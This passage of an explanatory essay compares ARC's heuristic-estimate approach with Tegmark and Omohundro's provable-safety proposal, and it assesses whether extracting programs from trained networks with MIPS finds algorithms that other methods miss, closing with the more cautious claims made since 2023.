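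Here the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect this in general. In a follow-up, ARC compares a program that makes such estimates to a proof checker, except that the program takes arguments about a quantity and returns an estimate. For the sum of 20 unknown digits, the program would start with 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. If it is given that two of the digits are 5 and 4, it computes 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5, which is still 90, and if it is given all 20, it returns the exact sum.

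The weakness of ARC's approach is that an estimate can change when someone discovers more structure, and an adversary would look for the structure everyone else has missed. Tegmark and Omohundro design for such adversaries, which is one reason they insist on proof. Their plan also avoids the problem of irrelevant interactions, because the proof is about the extracted code, which doesn't contain the network's stray terms. But it only works if the extraction does, while ARC's approach keeps the network and all of its abilities.

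### What extraction adds when language models write verified code

Under the proposal, the safety guarantee comes from the proof, so a program extracted by MIPS is no safer than one written by a language model if both are proven to meet the same specification. Language models can already write many verified programs, so extracting programs from trained networks is worth the effort only if it finds programs that other methods miss.

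Michaud and colleagues argue that MIPS might discover entirely new algorithms because it learns from examples "without human hints", while language models learn from code that people wrote. They also describe MIPS as extending symbolic regression from single formulas to programs with loops. This would make it useful for scientists who have sequences of measurements and no existing code to imitate.

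The highlighted discovery is the ripple-carry adder, which engineers have known for a long time. The most surprising of the other published programs is probably the one for the spring task, but its rule is the same as Verlet integration, a standard method for simulating motion in physics. The benchmark was unlikely to produce anything new, because the training examples almost certainly came from programs that already solved the tasks.

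A better test would be a task where people can generate correct examples without knowing a good method, such as factoring. Anyone can create millions of examples by multiplying pairs of primes, but no published method factors very large numbers quickly on an ordinary computer. The specification is also easy to write, since the factors have to multiply to the input. A small recurrent network would almost certainly fail to learn a fast method, though. If a larger one did, users could check its answers by multiplying the factors, so extracting a program would be valuable mainly because people could learn the method from it.

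The small networks that predict the choices of animals and people are a more realistic case, because some of their rules were new to researchers. Here the extracted rule is the result, and it can be checked only against more data.

### Narrower claims since 2023

Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" in their paper's subtitle. In the more cautious joint paper of 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio of methods that includes ordinary testing, accept probability bounds where proofs are out of reach, and stress that partial successes such as verified sensors or remote off-switches would be worth having on their own. In his talk, Tegmark first asks for provable safety bounds, then corrects this to quantitative ones "at least".

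*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field that Tegmark and Michaud wrote with many others, concludes that fully automating today's methods would not produce satisfactory explanations of what models do. Existing tools can find which parts of a network matter for a task, but they don't automatically work out what those parts do. MIPS automates that second step for its small networks.

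The review also notes that formal verification may require understanding a network across its entire range of tasks, whereas detecting one kind of bad behaviour may require only a small part of that understanding. Current explanations often describe a network's average performance on a task well but its behaviour on individual inputs badly. A program based on such an explanation would give wrong answers on some inputs, and a verifier with a good specification would reject it. Most of the tasks researchers have chosen, including those in the MIPS benchmark, are also simple to define and study, which makes the general problem look easier than it is.
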